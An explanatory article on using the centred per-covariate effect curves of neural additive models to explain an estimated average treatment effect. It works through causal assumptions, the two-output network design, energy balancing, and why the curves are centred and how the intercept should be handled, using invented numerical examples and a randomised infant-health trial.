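# Explaining an estimated average treatment effect with the per-covariate curves of a neural additive model

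## What is being explained, and to whom?

A neural additive model (NAM) predicts an outcome by adding up the outputs of several small neural networks, each of which reads one characteristic of a person, such as age or birth weight. Researchers can use a NAM to estimate the average treatment effect, a single number for how much a treatment changes an outcome on average. Because each characteristic has its own network, they can also draw its share of the estimated effect as a curve. They can then use these curves to explain the estimate to a doctor or a health official who has to act on it.

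### Two outcomes per child, one of them visible

The Infant Health and Development Program was a randomised trial that started in 1985. According to *Results at age 8 years of early intervention for low-birth-weight premature infants*, a follow-up of the trial, 377 of the 985 premature babies received special services for their first three years, and the other 608 received follow-up only. The services included high-quality child care and home visits by specialists. At age three, the treated children did better on cognitive tests. People who develop methods for estimating treatment effects often test them on a partly simulated version of these data. Chen, Yin and Long (2022), in *Covariate-Balancing-Aware Interpretable Deep Learning Models for Treatment Effect Estimation*, fitted a neural additive model (NAM) to a version with 747 children and drew the resulting curves.

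Each baby in the trial has two potential outcomes. $Y(1)$ is the test score the child would get at age three with the services, and $Y(0)$ is the score the same child would get without them. If these were 95 and 88, the services would raise the child's score by 7 points. But nobody can calculate this difference for an actual child, because each child grows up either with the services or without them, so only one of the two scores ever exists. A bigger trial doesn't solve this problem, because each additional child is also missing one score.

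Averages are easier. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean difference between the two potential outcomes over a population:

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)] = \mathbb{E}[Y(1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$$

The second equality holds because an average of differences is a difference of averages. It makes estimating an ATE possible, since the two averages on the right can come from different children.

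A covariate is a characteristic measured before treatment, and the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) is the mean treatment effect among people with given covariate values, $\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]$. The infant trial had separate strata for babies of up to 2,000 g and babies of 2,001 to 2,500 g, so the mean effect in each stratum is a CATE. With birth weight in grams and two dozen further covariates, the CATE becomes a function of many variables, but it is still an average. Chen and colleagues use "individual treatment effect" both for a child's own $Y(1) - Y(0)$ and for the mean effect at that child's covariate values. The two can differ because babies with the same covariate values may respond differently.

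A treatment can affect most people in a population even when the ATE is zero. Hernán and Robins (2020), in the standard textbook *Causal Inference*, invent a population of 20 heart patients for whom both potential outcomes are known. Ten would die if all 20 received a transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the ATE is zero. Yet the transplant kills six patients and saves six others. Splitting the patients by sex shows some of this variation, because the transplant raises the risk of death from 0.4 to 0.6 among the women and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4 among the men. A covariate is called an effect modifier, as sex is here, if the treatment effect varies with it, whether or not it causes the variation.

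### What observational data need before they yield an effect

In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to treatment at random, so the control group shows roughly how the treated group would have fared without it. In most medical data, doctors and patients chose the treatment, often for reasons related to the outcome. Estimating an ATE from such data requires three assumptions.

The most troublesome assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding. Among people with the same measured covariates, who got treated must be unrelated to how they would have fared with or without treatment; in symbols, $\{Y(0), Y(1)\} \perp A \mid X$, where $A$ is 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest. (NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology* lists exchangeability, ignorability and unconfoundedness as other names for it.) Suppose surgeons prefer to give donor hearts to non-smokers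 and nobody recorded who smoked. The transplanted patients would have lived longer even without the transplant, and the estimated effect of the transplant would include that difference. As Hernán and Robins point out, no one can check the assumption against the data, because the check would require the outcomes that untreated people would have had under treatment. Recording more covariates makes the assumption more believable but cannot confirm it.

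Overlap between the arms (the treated and control groups) means that people with any given covariate values had some chance of being in either arm: $0 < P(A = 1 \mid X = x) < 1$. If every baby under 1,000 g had received the services, the data would contain no untreated babies of that weight to compare them with. A fitted model would still estimate an untreated outcome for these babies by extending the pattern it found among heavier ones, and a plotted curve would continue through that weight range without a break.

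Analysts also assume that one person's treatment doesn't alter another person's outcome (no interference). Vaccination is the obvious case where this fails. Hernán and Robins mention educational programmes as another, which is a slight problem for the infant trial, since a treated toddler may well pass on some of what they learned to an untreated playmate. Chen and colleagues tie this assumption to a further condition, that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment the person received. This requires the treatment to be reasonably well defined.

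A NAM needs the same assumptions as any other model that estimates an effect from these covariates. If those assumptions fail, its curves may accurately describe a biased estimate.

### The plug-in estimate

If the assumptions hold, the mean outcome among treated people with covariates $x$ equals the mean of $Y(1)$ among everyone with covariates $x$, and the same holds for the control arm and $Y(0)$. These two means, written $\mu_1(x)$ and $\mu_0(x)$, are ordinary prediction targets, and the CATE is their difference, $\mu_1(x) - \mu_0(x)$.

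The recipe that follows from this is short. Fit a model that predicts the outcome from the covariates and the treatment. Then make two predictions for every person in the sample, one with the treatment switched on and one with it switched off, regardless of what that person really received. Subtract, and average over the sample:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \hat{\mu}_1(X_i) - \hat{\mu}_0(X_i) \right)$$

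This is the plug-in estimate of the ATE, so called because the model's predictions take the place of the unknown means.

In their textbook, Hernán and Robins work through an example with 1,566 cigarette smokers, 403 of whom quit. Over about ten years, the quitters gained 2.5 kg more than the others. But the two groups also differed in other things that predict weight gain, so they fit a regression with nine covariates, including age, sex, exercise and starting weight. The average predicted weight gain is 5.18 kg when everyone is set to "quit" and 1.66 kg when everyone is set to "did not quit". The plug-in estimate is therefore 3.5 kg (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 4.5), which is 1 kg more than the raw difference.

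The 3.5 kg estimate is easy to explain because the regression lets the effect of quitting vary only with the number of cigarettes smoked a day, and only along a straight line. The subtraction for each smoker therefore gives a constant plus a slope times cigarettes per day, and everything else cancels. A graph of that line is a complete explanation. But this regression could never have found an effect that varies with age or levels off among heavy smokers, because its formula doesn't allow for either. A large neural network can represent both, but nobody can read its formula. NAMs are an attempt to get some of that flexibility in a model that can still be explained with graphs.

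### From straight lines to small networks

Ordinary linear regression predicts the mean outcome as $\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$, so each covariate contributes along a straight line. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, kept the addition and dropped the straight lines. They replaced each term $\beta_j x_j$ with a smooth function of $x_j$ whose form the data determine. To estimate one they used a scatterplot smoother, for instance a procedure that fits a short line through the points near each value of the covariate and moves along. With several covariates, the procedure estimates the functions one at a time. The general form is

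$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]\big) = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{p} f_k(x_k)$$

Each $f_k$ is a shape function, which takes the value of one covariate and returns that covariate's contribution to the sum. No term depends on more than one covariate.

The $g$ on the left is the link function, which is needed because a sum of contributions can be any number, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. For yes-or-no outcomes such as death, the usual choice is the log-odds, $g(p) = \log[p/(1-p)]$, which can take any value. The contributions then add up in log-odds, where equal steps are not equal steps in risk. If a treatment lowers everybody's log-odds of death by 1, a patient whose risk was 50% drops to about 27%, a reduction of 23 percentage points, but a patient who started at 10% drops to about 4%, a reduction of only 6. A chart in log-odds would show the same benefit for both. Hernán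 and Robins recommend using differences in risk to identify who benefits most, so a reader of such a chart has to check its vertical axis first. The outcome in the infant data is a test score, so the model that Chen and colleagues use there has no link function, and its contributions are in test-score points.

Additive models still sum their shape functions, but the functions themselves have changed a good deal since 1986. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe the move from smoothing splines (smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces) to boosted decision trees, which came into use around 2012 and can follow sudden jumps that splines smooth over. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, then made every shape function a neural network and trained all the networks together with the usual gradient-based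 procedure. A typical network is very small, with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units.

Restricting a neural network to a sum of one curve per covariate reduces its accuracy somewhat, and how much depends on the data. For predicting deaths in intensive care, Agarwal and colleagues report an accuracy score (1 would be perfect) of 0.830 for the NAM, 0.832 for an unrestricted neural network and 0.791 for logistic regression. The loss was larger for Californian house prices, where the NAM's typical error was 0.562 against 0.492 for the unrestricted network.

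In return, one can plot the model. The usual alternative is to train an unrestricted network and explain it afterwards. LIME, a well-known tool for this, explains a single prediction by fitting a simple model, such as a short linear formula, to the network's behavior around that case. A doctor who reads the result learns about the simple model, which may not match the network. Agarwal and colleagues object that such explanations are often unfaithful to what the network computes and often give no view of it as a whole. A NAM needs no second model because the plotted functions themselves produce the prediction, so the paper calls the plots an exact description of how the NAM makes it. Chen and colleagues extend this claim to the estimated ATE, which needs a separate argument.

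### The person looking at the chart

Chen and colleagues have in mind a decision-maker "from medicine" who wants to understand how the estimated ATE is associated with risk factors. This description could fit several people with different needs.

Some readers want to check the model. Agarwal and colleagues went through their intensive-care plots with a doctor for this purpose. Someone who knows the field may spot a curve that bends the wrong way, and then trust the estimate less or look for a fault in the data. This use requires only that the curves show what the model does, so the reader doesn't have to believe they show anything about biology.

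The ATE alone may be useless to a doctor deciding whom to treat. In the invented transplant population, the ATE is zero, but a doctor who knew only the patients' sex would still do well to operate on the men and not on the women. By contrast, variation between groups matters little to an official in charge of fluoridating a country's water. The water reaches every household, so Hernán and Robins treat the average effect as the main quantity of interest in that case.

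Others want to apply the result to a different population. An ATE depends on the mix of people it averages over. If the transplant population were 80% women instead of half, with the same effects within each sex, the ATE would go from zero to an extra 12 deaths per 100 patients ($0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.12$). Similarly, a hospital whose babies are lighter than those in the infant trial could use an account of how the effect varies with birth weight to recompute the average for its own babies. The new average may still be wrong, since the two populations can differ in effect modifiers that nobody measured. Hernán and Robins regard applying an effect to another population as an assumption that rests on knowledge of the subject. They expect that most experts would apply the effects of cholesterol drugs in Europeans to Canadians, but would not apply the health effects of an extra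 $100 of household income in Niger to the Netherlands.

These readers expect a lot from a page of curves, and Zhang and colleagues argue for restraint in calling additive models interpretable or fit for safety-critical work. What can such a reader learn from the curves about a single number, the estimated average treatment effect?

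## How does the model give each covariate its own effect curve?

To show how an effect varies with birth weight, a model must let birth weight and treatment interact, which an ordinary NAM doesn't do. If the treatment were one more input, it would get its own shape function $f_A$, and switching the treatment on would change every child's prediction by the same amount, $f_A(1) - f_A(0)$. The birth-weight term would be identical in the two predictions and would cancel, so there would be no varying effect to plot against birth weight. Chen and colleagues avoid this by giving each covariate's network two outputs, one for each treatment arm.

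### One covariate, two outputs

Take child $i$ and covariate $j$, say birth weight. The birth-weight network reads $x_{ij}$ and turns it into an intermediate number $z_{ij}$. From $z_{ij}$ it computes $q_j(x_{ij}, 1)$, which is birth weight's contribution to the predicted score with the services, and $q_j(x_{ij}, 0)$, its contribution to the predicted score without them. It computes both for every child, whichever arm the child was really in. The prediction for arm $a$ is the sum over all $p$ covariates:

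$$\hat{Y}_i(a) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} q_j(x_{ij}, a)$$

The two-output design comes from Shalit, Johansson and Sontag (2016), in *Estimating individual treatment effect*. Their network passes all the covariates together through shared layers, so it isn't additive, and then splits into two "heads", one per arm. Each child's recorded score trains only the head for that child's arm. But according to *A Primer on Deep Learning for Causal Inference* (2021), errors from both heads adjust the shared layers, so every child's data helps train them. Chen and colleagues build a small version of this two-headed network for each covariate.

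Sharing helps when the two predicted outcomes are similar, as a child's scores with and without the services usually are. Agarwal and colleagues tested a related design on six artificial prediction tasks whose true functions were the same for two covariates and differed only for the third. With 2,500 training examples, a NAM that learned all six tasks together had a mean squared error of 0.71, compared with 1.08 for NAMs that learned one task each.

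Sharing also restricts the effect curve somewhat. Since $z_{ij}$ is a single number, any two birth weights with the same $z$ get the same pair of outputs and therefore the same effect. If each output were a multiple of $z$ plus a constant, the effect curve would be a stretched, shrunken or flipped copy of the control curve. It can take a different shape only if the network maps $z$ to the outputs nonlinearly.

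### From two curves to one

The effect curve of covariate $j$ is the difference between its two outputs:

$$d_j(x_j) = q_j(x_j, 1) - q_j(x_j, 0)$$

The estimated CATE is the prediction with treatment minus the prediction without it. Both are sums over the same covariates, so one can subtract term by term:

$$\hat{\tau}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} q_j(x_j, 1) - \sum_{j=1}^{p} q_j(x_j, 0) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} d_j(x_j)$$

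The plug-in estimate of the ATE is the mean of this over the sample, and the order of the two sums doesn't matter:

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{p} d_j(x_{ij}) = \sum_{j=1}^{p}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_j(x_{ij})\right)$$

Here is an invented example with two children and two covariates. All the entries are in test-score points.

| | Birth weight | Neonatal health index | Sum |
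|---|---|---|---|
| Child 1, with services | 52 | 41 | 93 |
| Child 1, without | 47 | 39 | 86 |
| **Child 1, effect** | **5** | **2** | **7** |
| Child 2, with services | 55 | 38 | 93 |
| Child 2, without | 52 | 37 | 89 |
| **Child 2, effect** | **3** | **1** | **4** |
| **Mean effect** | **4** | **1.5** | **5.5** |

The plug-in estimate is 5.5, which is both the average of the children's effects (7 and 4) and the sum of the covariates' mean contributions (4 and 1.5). The split into 4 and 1.5 means little by itself, because adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. This is why the curves are centred.

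A covariate can strongly predict the outcome and still have a flat effect curve. If heavier babies score 10 points more than lighter ones in both arms, subtracting the untreated curve from the treated one cancels the difference. A covariate can also seem irrelevant from the treated curve alone and still have a sloped effect curve. If scores rise with birth weight among untreated children but are level among treated ones, the effect curve slopes downwards.

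All this relies on the model having no link function. With a log-odds link, one couldn't get the difference in risk by adding curves.

### What the training minimises

Chen and colleagues train the network by minimising an objective with two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i(A_i)\big)^2 + \alpha \sum_{a=0}^{1} \sqrt{\mathcal{E}(F_a^{w}, F)}$$

The left part is the squared error between each child's recorded score and the prediction for the arm that child was in. The right part measures balance between the arms. It gives each child a weight $w_i$ and compares the weighted covariate distribution in each arm, $F_a^{w}$ ($a$ is 1 for treated, 0 for control), with the covariate distribution in the whole sample, $F$. The weights can't be negative, and in each arm they must add up to the number of children in that arm. The constant $\alpha$, which sets the importance of balance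 relative to prediction error, is 0.05 in the experiments.

The measure $\mathcal{E}$ is the energy distance, and the idea of choosing weights to minimise it comes from Huling and Mak (2020), in *Energy Balancing of Covariate Distributions*. For two distributions $G$ and $H$ it is

$$\mathcal{E}(G, H) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|Z - V\| - \mathbb{E}\|Z - Z'\| - \mathbb{E}\|V - V'\|$$

where $Z$ and $Z'$ are independent random draws from $G$, and $V$ and $V'$ from $H$. It compares how far apart people from different groups are, on average, with how far apart people from the same group are. If both groups have the same mix of covariates, the terms cancel and the distance is zero. Otherwise it is positive. (The preprint by Chen and colleagues doubles the last two terms in its sample formulas. That would put two identical groups at a negative distance, which has no real square root, so anyone implementing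 the method should use Huling and Mak's version.)

Suppose a study has eight babies, four of 1 kg and four of 2 kg. Three light babies and one heavy one got the services, and the other four didn't. The energy distance between the treated arm and the whole sample is $2 \times 0.5 - 0.375 - 0.5 = 0.125$. If each light treated baby gets a weight of 2/3 and the heavy one a weight of 2, light and heavy babies each carry half the weight in the treated arm, as in the whole sample, and the distance drops to zero. In the control arm, a weight of 2 for the light baby and 2/3 for each heavy one also brings the distance to zero.

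Suppose light babies score 90 with the services and 80 without, and heavy babies score 104 and 100. The ATE is 7, the mean of 10 and 4. But the raw mean is 93.5 in the treated arm and 95 in the control arm, so the services seem to do harm. The weighted means are 97 and 90, which differ by the correct 7. Huling and Mak show that the systematic error of a weighted comparison comes from the remaining imbalance between the weighted arms and the whole sample. The usual alternative is to model each person's probability of treatment and weight by its inverse, but they note that even mild mistakes in that model can cause substantial bias. Energy balancing doesn't need such a model. It also doesn't use the outcomes, which they consider an advantage because an analyst can't adjust the weights to get a preferred result.

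### The balancing term doesn't touch the curves

A NAM would also get 7 in this example without any weights. It would learn the four means (90, 80, 104 and 100), take the differences 10 and 4, and average them over all eight babies. So it isn't obvious what the weights should add to the network, and they add nothing in the objective as written.

The squared error does not depend on the weights, and the energy distances depend only on the covariates, the arms and the weights, so minimising the two parts separately gives the same solution as minimising them together. Any positive $\alpha$ therefore gives the same network, and deleting the balancing part would not change the effect curves or the plug-in estimate. Chen and colleagues write that the fitted model "implicitly contains" the weights, but their formula for the network does not include them.

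Shalit and colleagues also penalise imbalance, but their penalty does change the network. It compares the treated and control groups after the covariates have passed through the shared layers, so training can reduce the penalty by changing those layers.

The missing link is present in the theory but seems to have been lost in the objective. Chen and colleagues start from an upper bound on the error in the estimated effect. The weighted version of that bound applies the weights to both the energy distances and the prediction errors, so an error on the heavy treated baby above would count three times as much as an error on a light one. The objective keeps the weights in the distances but drops them from the errors.

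This matters most where an arm has few people. If few of the treated babies are heavy, the treated curve and the effect curve both depend on only a few scores at high birth weights. Weighting the errors would give those scores more influence on the fit. Instead, the curves come from plain least squares, and any adjustment for confounding depends on the shape functions fitting well in both arms. The paper reports smaller errors for this version than for the network of Shalit and colleagues on both its benchmarks, but if the code follows the formula, the balancing term can't be the reason. The weights affect the network only in a fuller version of the model, which adds a weighted correction to the objective.

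### Learning the effect curve directly

In the two-output design, the effect curve is a by-product of two other curves. Caron, Baio and Manolopoulou (2022), in *Interpretable Deep Causal Learning for Moderation Effects*, give it a network of its own:

$$Y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \mu_j(x_{ij}) + A_i \sum_{j=1}^{p} \tau_j(x_{ij}) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. For an untreated person, $A_i = 0$ and only the baseline curves $\mu_j$ contribute to the prediction. For a treated person, the model adds the effect curves $\tau_j$. All the networks train together on a single prediction error.

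Mathematically, this is the same model as before, with $\mu_j(x_j) = q_j(x_j, 0)$ and $\tau_j = d_j$. The two designs differ in which curves the analyst can smooth. The usual smoothing tools are a smaller network, a penalty on large parameters, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. In the two-output design, these tools act on the arm curves. Suppose scores rise in sudden steps as birth weight increases, while the services add 7 points at every weight. The arm curves must be flexible enough to follow the steps. Because the data are noisy, the fitted steps will fall at slightly different weights in the two arms, and subtracting one curve from the other leaves a spike at each mismatch. Smoothing the arm curves would shrink the spikes but also blur the real steps. With separate networks, the analyst can leave the baseline curve flexible and smooth only the effect curve.

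Caron and colleagues make a similar point with the variance of a difference:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{f}_1 - \hat{f}_0) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat{f}_1) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{f}_0) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{f}_1, \hat{f}_0)$$

If two unrelated models each have a standard error of 2 points at some birth weight, their difference has a standard error of about 2.8. Shared layers should reduce the standard error of the difference, since the errors in the two arms will then tend to move together and partly cancel, but the analyst cannot directly control the size of the reduction.

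In the simulation, each baseline curve has a network with two hidden layers of 20 units, or about 480 parameters, and each effect curve has one with a single hidden layer of 50 units, or about 150. The simulated data have 2,000 people and ten covariates. The true baseline includes an exponential, a square and an absolute value, while the true effect is just $3 + 0.8x_1^2$. The learned effect curve for $x_1$ followed $0.8x_1^2$ closely. Separating the baseline from the effect seems to have helped most, since even without additive networks it cut the typical error in the CATE from 1.07, with two unrelated networks, to 0.36.

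These data suit the design, since nine of the ten true effect curves are flat. Caron and colleagues justify the stronger smoothing by the common belief that effects follow simpler patterns than outcomes. This assumption is often reasonable, but it may not hold. If a benefit stopped abruptly at 2,000 g, heavy smoothing would make it appear to decline gradually, and a doctor couldn't tell the difference from the chart.

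### An earlier version and a simpler one

In the original NAM paper, Agarwal and colleagues used data from over 3,000 Covid-19 patients to train a NAM that outputs treatment benefits. Medical records don't contain a patient's treatment benefit, so they could not train the NAM on it directly. Instead, they used the NAM's outputs as the parameters of a personalised model of the patient's risk of death under treatment. They compared the predicted risks with the deaths that occurred and passed the errors back through the risk model into the NAM. This requires every part of the model to be differentiable, which rules out boosted trees.

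One set of curves plots the estimated benefit of three kinds of drug against the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes, two types of white blood cell. A high ratio is a sign of inflammation and severe Covid-19. As the ratio rose, the estimated benefit fell for anticoagulants and NSAIDs (anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen) and rose slightly for glucocorticoids. Agarwal and colleagues find this medically plausible, because anticoagulants act on a different process and NSAIDs are weak. But doctors chose who got each drug, so unmeasured confounding could also have shaped the curves.

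One doesn't need neural networks to draw effect curves. Li, Harhay and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Machine Learning to Estimate Individualized Treatment Effects in Cluster-Randomized Trials*, compare ten methods for trials that randomise whole clinics or communities. One of the ten is a spline model with the same structure as Caron's, in which every covariate has a baseline curve and a "by-treatment" curve that counts only for treated people. The model also has a term for each clinic, which cancels in the subtraction. Its estimated CATE is

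$$\hat{\tau}(x) = \hat{\beta}_A + \sum_{r} \hat{f}^{\tau}_r(x_r)$$

where $\hat{f}^{\tau}_r$ is the by-treatment curve of covariate $r$ and $\hat{\beta}_A$ is a constant. Baseline and effect curves have separate smoothing penalties, as Caron and colleagues would want, but here the fitting procedure estimates the strength of each penalty from the data. With a neural network, the analyst has to settle this by choosing layer sizes and dropout rates. The spline model runs in mgcv, a package for the statistics language R, so a research team can easily fit one next to a NAM and see whether the curves agree.

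### Drawing the plot

The birth-weight curve shows the birth-weight network's treated output minus its control output, computed at a grid of values from the lightest baby to the heaviest. The other covariates aren't needed, since birth weight contributes the same amount whatever their values are. The horizontal axis shows birth weight in grams, and the vertical axis shows $d_j$ in test-score points. A yes-or-no covariate, such as being a twin, has two levels instead of a curve. With about 25 covariates, all the panels can fit on one page. Published plots usually show centred curves, so zero on the vertical axis marks the covariate's average contribution, not the absence of a treatment effect.

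Chen and colleagues are a little unclear about what they plot. In the text, they describe the plotted function as $q_j(x_{ij})$ without saying which arm it belongs to, but in the caption they present the figure as an estimate of the treatment effect. Only the difference $d_j$ fits the caption, because either output alone describes a predicted score. In a reproduction of the figure, labeling the vertical axis as $d_j$ would make this clear.

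A neural network starts training from random parameters, so two runs on the same data can give different curves. Agarwal and colleagues therefore train a set of NAMs, called an ensemble (a hundred of them for some plots), and draw each one's shape function as a thin, semi-transparent blue line in the same panel. The lines overlap into a dark band where the models agree and spread apart where they disagree. Chen and colleagues do the same with their curves. For an effect curve, the two arm curves have to be subtracted within each model before the differences are drawn, because the spread of the arm curves doesn't determine the spread of their difference. Caron and colleagues draw a shaded band instead. They train one model with dropout, run it many times with different units switched off, and compute the band from the variation in the results.

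Agarwal and colleagues draw pink bars behind the lines, with darker bars where there are more data. A reader can then discount a sharp bend in a pale region, where a few patients may have produced it. Chen and colleagues mention the blue lines in their description but not the bars, which are even more necessary for effect curves. Effect curves need separate bars for the treated and control arms, for instance along the top and bottom edges of the panel. A single set counts both arms together, so a range of birth weights with 100 untreated babies and no treated ones would be dark pink, even though the effect curve there would rest on an extrapolation.

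## Why are the curves centred, and where does the average effect go?

The shape of an effect curve comes from the data, but its height is partly an arbitrary result of training, because a constant can move from one curve to another without changing any prediction. Someone therefore has to choose a zero point for each curve before a doctor can interpret its height.

### Two fits that agree about every patient

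An invented drug study has two covariates. Sex, $x_1$, is 1 for women and 0 for men. Half the patients are women, so $x_1$ has a mean of 0.5. A severity score, $x_2$, runs from 1 to 9 and has a mean of 3. Two teams each fit a NAM and get the following effect curves, in points on a recovery scale.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect curve of sex, $d_1$ | $1 + 2x_1$ | $6 + 2x_1$ |
| Effect curve of severity, $d_2$ | $5 - x_2$ | $-x_2$ |
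| Estimated effect for a patient | $6 + 2x_1 - x_2$ | $6 + 2x_1 - x_2$ |
| Mean contribution of sex | 2 | 7 |
| Mean contribution of severity | 2 | −3 |
| **Plug-in estimate of the ATE** | **4** | **4** |

The two models give the same effect for every possible patient, so no amount of data could distinguish between them. But a doctor would read the two charts differently. Sex and severity each seem to account for half of the benefit in Team A's chart, while in Team B's, sex seems to account for more than all of it and severity seems to cancel some.

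Zhang and colleagues give the general form of the problem. For any constant $\Delta$, the curves $f_1 + \Delta$ and $f_2 - \Delta$ have the same sum as $f_1$ and $f_2$. With 25 covariates, 24 such constants can vary freely. Their values depend on the random starting parameters and the path that training then follows. A penalty on large parameters may favour some values over others, but for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

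The differences along a curve don't have this problem. If a woman's severity were 3 instead of 1, her estimated effect would be 2 points lower in both models. More generally, if two sums of curves agree at every combination of covariate values, then changing one covariate alone must change both sums by the same amount. The two versions of that covariate's curve can therefore differ only by a constant. (This argument needs the combinations to occur. When one covariate nearly determines another, more than a constant can move between their curves, a problem known as concurvity.)

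Labour economists had the same difficulty splitting up wage gaps. They fit a separate wage regression to each of two groups of workers, and part of the gap in mean wages comes from differences between the two sets of coefficients. This "unexplained" part has the same form as a plug-in estimate, with the two groups in place of the two arms. Oaxaca and Ransom (1999), in *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, showed that the separate contributions of categorical covariates to this part are arbitrary, because they depend on which category the analyst leaves out as the reference.

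They note that continuous covariates have a similar problem, though it may cause less trouble in practice. Suppose the drug study had recorded severity from 0 to 8 instead of from 1 to 9. The same effect would then be written as $5 + 2x_1 - x_2$, and the mean contribution of $-x_2$ would go from −3 to −2, although no patient had changed. For categorical covariates, the economist Myeong-Su Yun proposed "normalized" regressions, which fix the constant and the coefficient of every category, much as centring fixes the constant and the height of each curve.

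### Subtracting the means

Let $m_j$ be the mean of effect curve $j$ over the $n$ people in the sample. The centred curve is

$$\tilde d_j(x_j) = d_j(x_j) - m_j, \qquad m_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_j(x_{ij})$$

If training happens to add 5 to a curve, the curve's mean also rises by 5, so subtracting the mean removes the shift. Both teams now get $2x_1 - 1$ for sex and $3 - x_2$ for severity.

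The general requirement is the sum-to-zero condition. For a curve of one covariate it is

$$\int \tilde d_j(x_j)\,\mu_j(dx_j) = 0$$

where $\mu_j$ is some chosen distribution of covariate $j$. If that is the distribution in the sample, the integral is just the mean over the sample. As Park, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, explain, two sets of components that both meet the condition and have the same sum must be the same, component by component. Their version of the condition also covers interaction terms, which can otherwise absorb part of a single-covariate curve.

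One can centre the curves after training, as above, or build the condition into the network, as Park and colleagues do. They make each curve by adding up multiples of S-shaped steps. Each step starts at 1 on the left and ends at a negative number on the right, which is set so that the step averages zero. The curve is therefore centred however many steps the network adds up and whatever multiples it uses. If only a few outlying people lie to the right of a step, its right-hand end has to be a huge negative number. To avoid this, Park and colleagues first replace each covariate's values with something close to their ranks.

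Centring removes a number from each curve, and the model has to keep these numbers somewhere or its estimates will change. The estimated CATE is the sum of the effect curves, so

$$\hat\tau(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} d_j(x_j) = \sum_{j=1}^{p} m_j + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \tilde d_j(x_j) = \hat\tau + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \tilde d_j(x_j)$$

The last step holds because the covariates' mean contributions add up to the plug-in estimate, $\hat\tau$, which is the effect intercept. For a woman with a severity of 1, the estimated effect is $4 + 1 + 2 = 7$. For a man with a severity of 9, it is $4 - 1 - 6 = -3$.

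Each centred curve averages zero over the sample, so the ATE equals the effect intercept. If the drug were 10 points worse for everybody, the ATE would be −6 instead of 4, but the centred curves would not change. A doctor therefore needs the effect intercept as well as the curves to tell whether the treatment helps on average.

Centring lets the analyst drop a curve without shifting the average. Agarwal and colleagues give this as one reason for centring an ordinary NAM, and it applies to treatment effects too. Without the centred severity curve, the estimated effect is $4 + (2x_1 - 1)$, which still averages 4. If the teams instead dropped their original, uncentred severity curves, Team A's estimated ATE would fall to 2 and Team B's would rise to 7.

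When a panel shows curves from several models, each curve needs to be centred separately before plotting. Uncentred, the two teams' sex curves would appear 5 points apart, and a reader would think the teams disagreed about the effect of sex, when they agree perfectly. After centring, the spread of the lines shows only how much the models differ in how the effect varies. The effect intercept captures how much they differ in the average effect, so it needs its own interval.

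### What the height of a curve stands for

Chen and colleagues caption their plots of the infant data by describing the vertical axis as the average treatment effect "attributed to each selected feature". But they also set the average of each plot to zero, so the average effect attributed to each covariate is zero, whatever the data set. The caption would still be wrong if the curves were uncentred. Their mean contributions would add up to the ATE, but the split between covariates would be arbitrary. With two covariates and an ATE of 4, the means could be 2 and 2 or 7 and −3.

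The birth-weight curve shows how far birth weight moves a child's estimated effect above or below the average effect, in test-score points. A caption could use that wording and then give the ATE. Where the curve is below zero, the effect is smaller than it would be if birth weight made its average contribution, but it may still be positive. In the drug study, the severity curve is at −2 for patients with a severity of 5, but women with that severity still gain 3 points.

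Some readers will find departures from an average hard to use. An alternative is to add the effect intercept to every curve, which turns the severity curve into $7 - x_2$. Its height is then the mean effect that the model would give if every patient had that severity and kept their own sex, so zero on the axis means no effect on average. However, the heights of the curves no longer sum to a patient's estimated effect. For a woman with a severity of 1, the sex panel shows 5 and the severity panel shows 6, which sum to 11 instead of the correct 7 because the ATE of 4 is counted twice.

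### One bias is not enough for two arms

Chen and colleagues took their centring method from the original NAM paper, which does not involve treatment arms. Agarwal and colleagues subtract each curve's mean over the training data, then add a single constant, or bias, so that the average prediction matches the average outcome in the data. This bias replaces everything that the subtraction removed. In a model of deaths in intensive care, a positive contribution then means a higher risk than the baseline, and a negative one means a lower risk.

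A model with two outputs per covariate makes two predictions for each person, and the means of those predictions differ by the ATE. Suppose the recipe centres both arms' curves over the whole sample. With a bias $b_a$ for each arm, the predictions are

$$\hat Y(a) = b_a + \sum_{j=1}^{p} \tilde q_j(x_j, a)$$

Each curve averages zero, so the mean prediction is $b_1$ with treatment and $b_0$ without it, and the ATE is $b_1 - b_0$. If the arms share one bias, this difference is zero regardless of the data.

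Suppose the patients in the drug study have a mean predicted score of 64 with the drug and 60 without it. If a random half of them took the drug, the mean recorded score is about 62. A single bias of 62 gives both arms a mean of 62, so the 4-point average benefit disappears. A man with a severity of 5, whom the drug helps by 1 point, then has an estimated effect of −3. The model needs a bias of 64 for the drug arm and 60 for the other arm, or equivalently a baseline of 60 and an effect intercept of 4.

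Subtracting the same constant from both outputs of a network would keep a single bias and leave the ATE unchanged. But the constant would cancel in the effect curve, so the curve's height would not change either, and one team would again get 2 and 2 while the other got 7 and −3.

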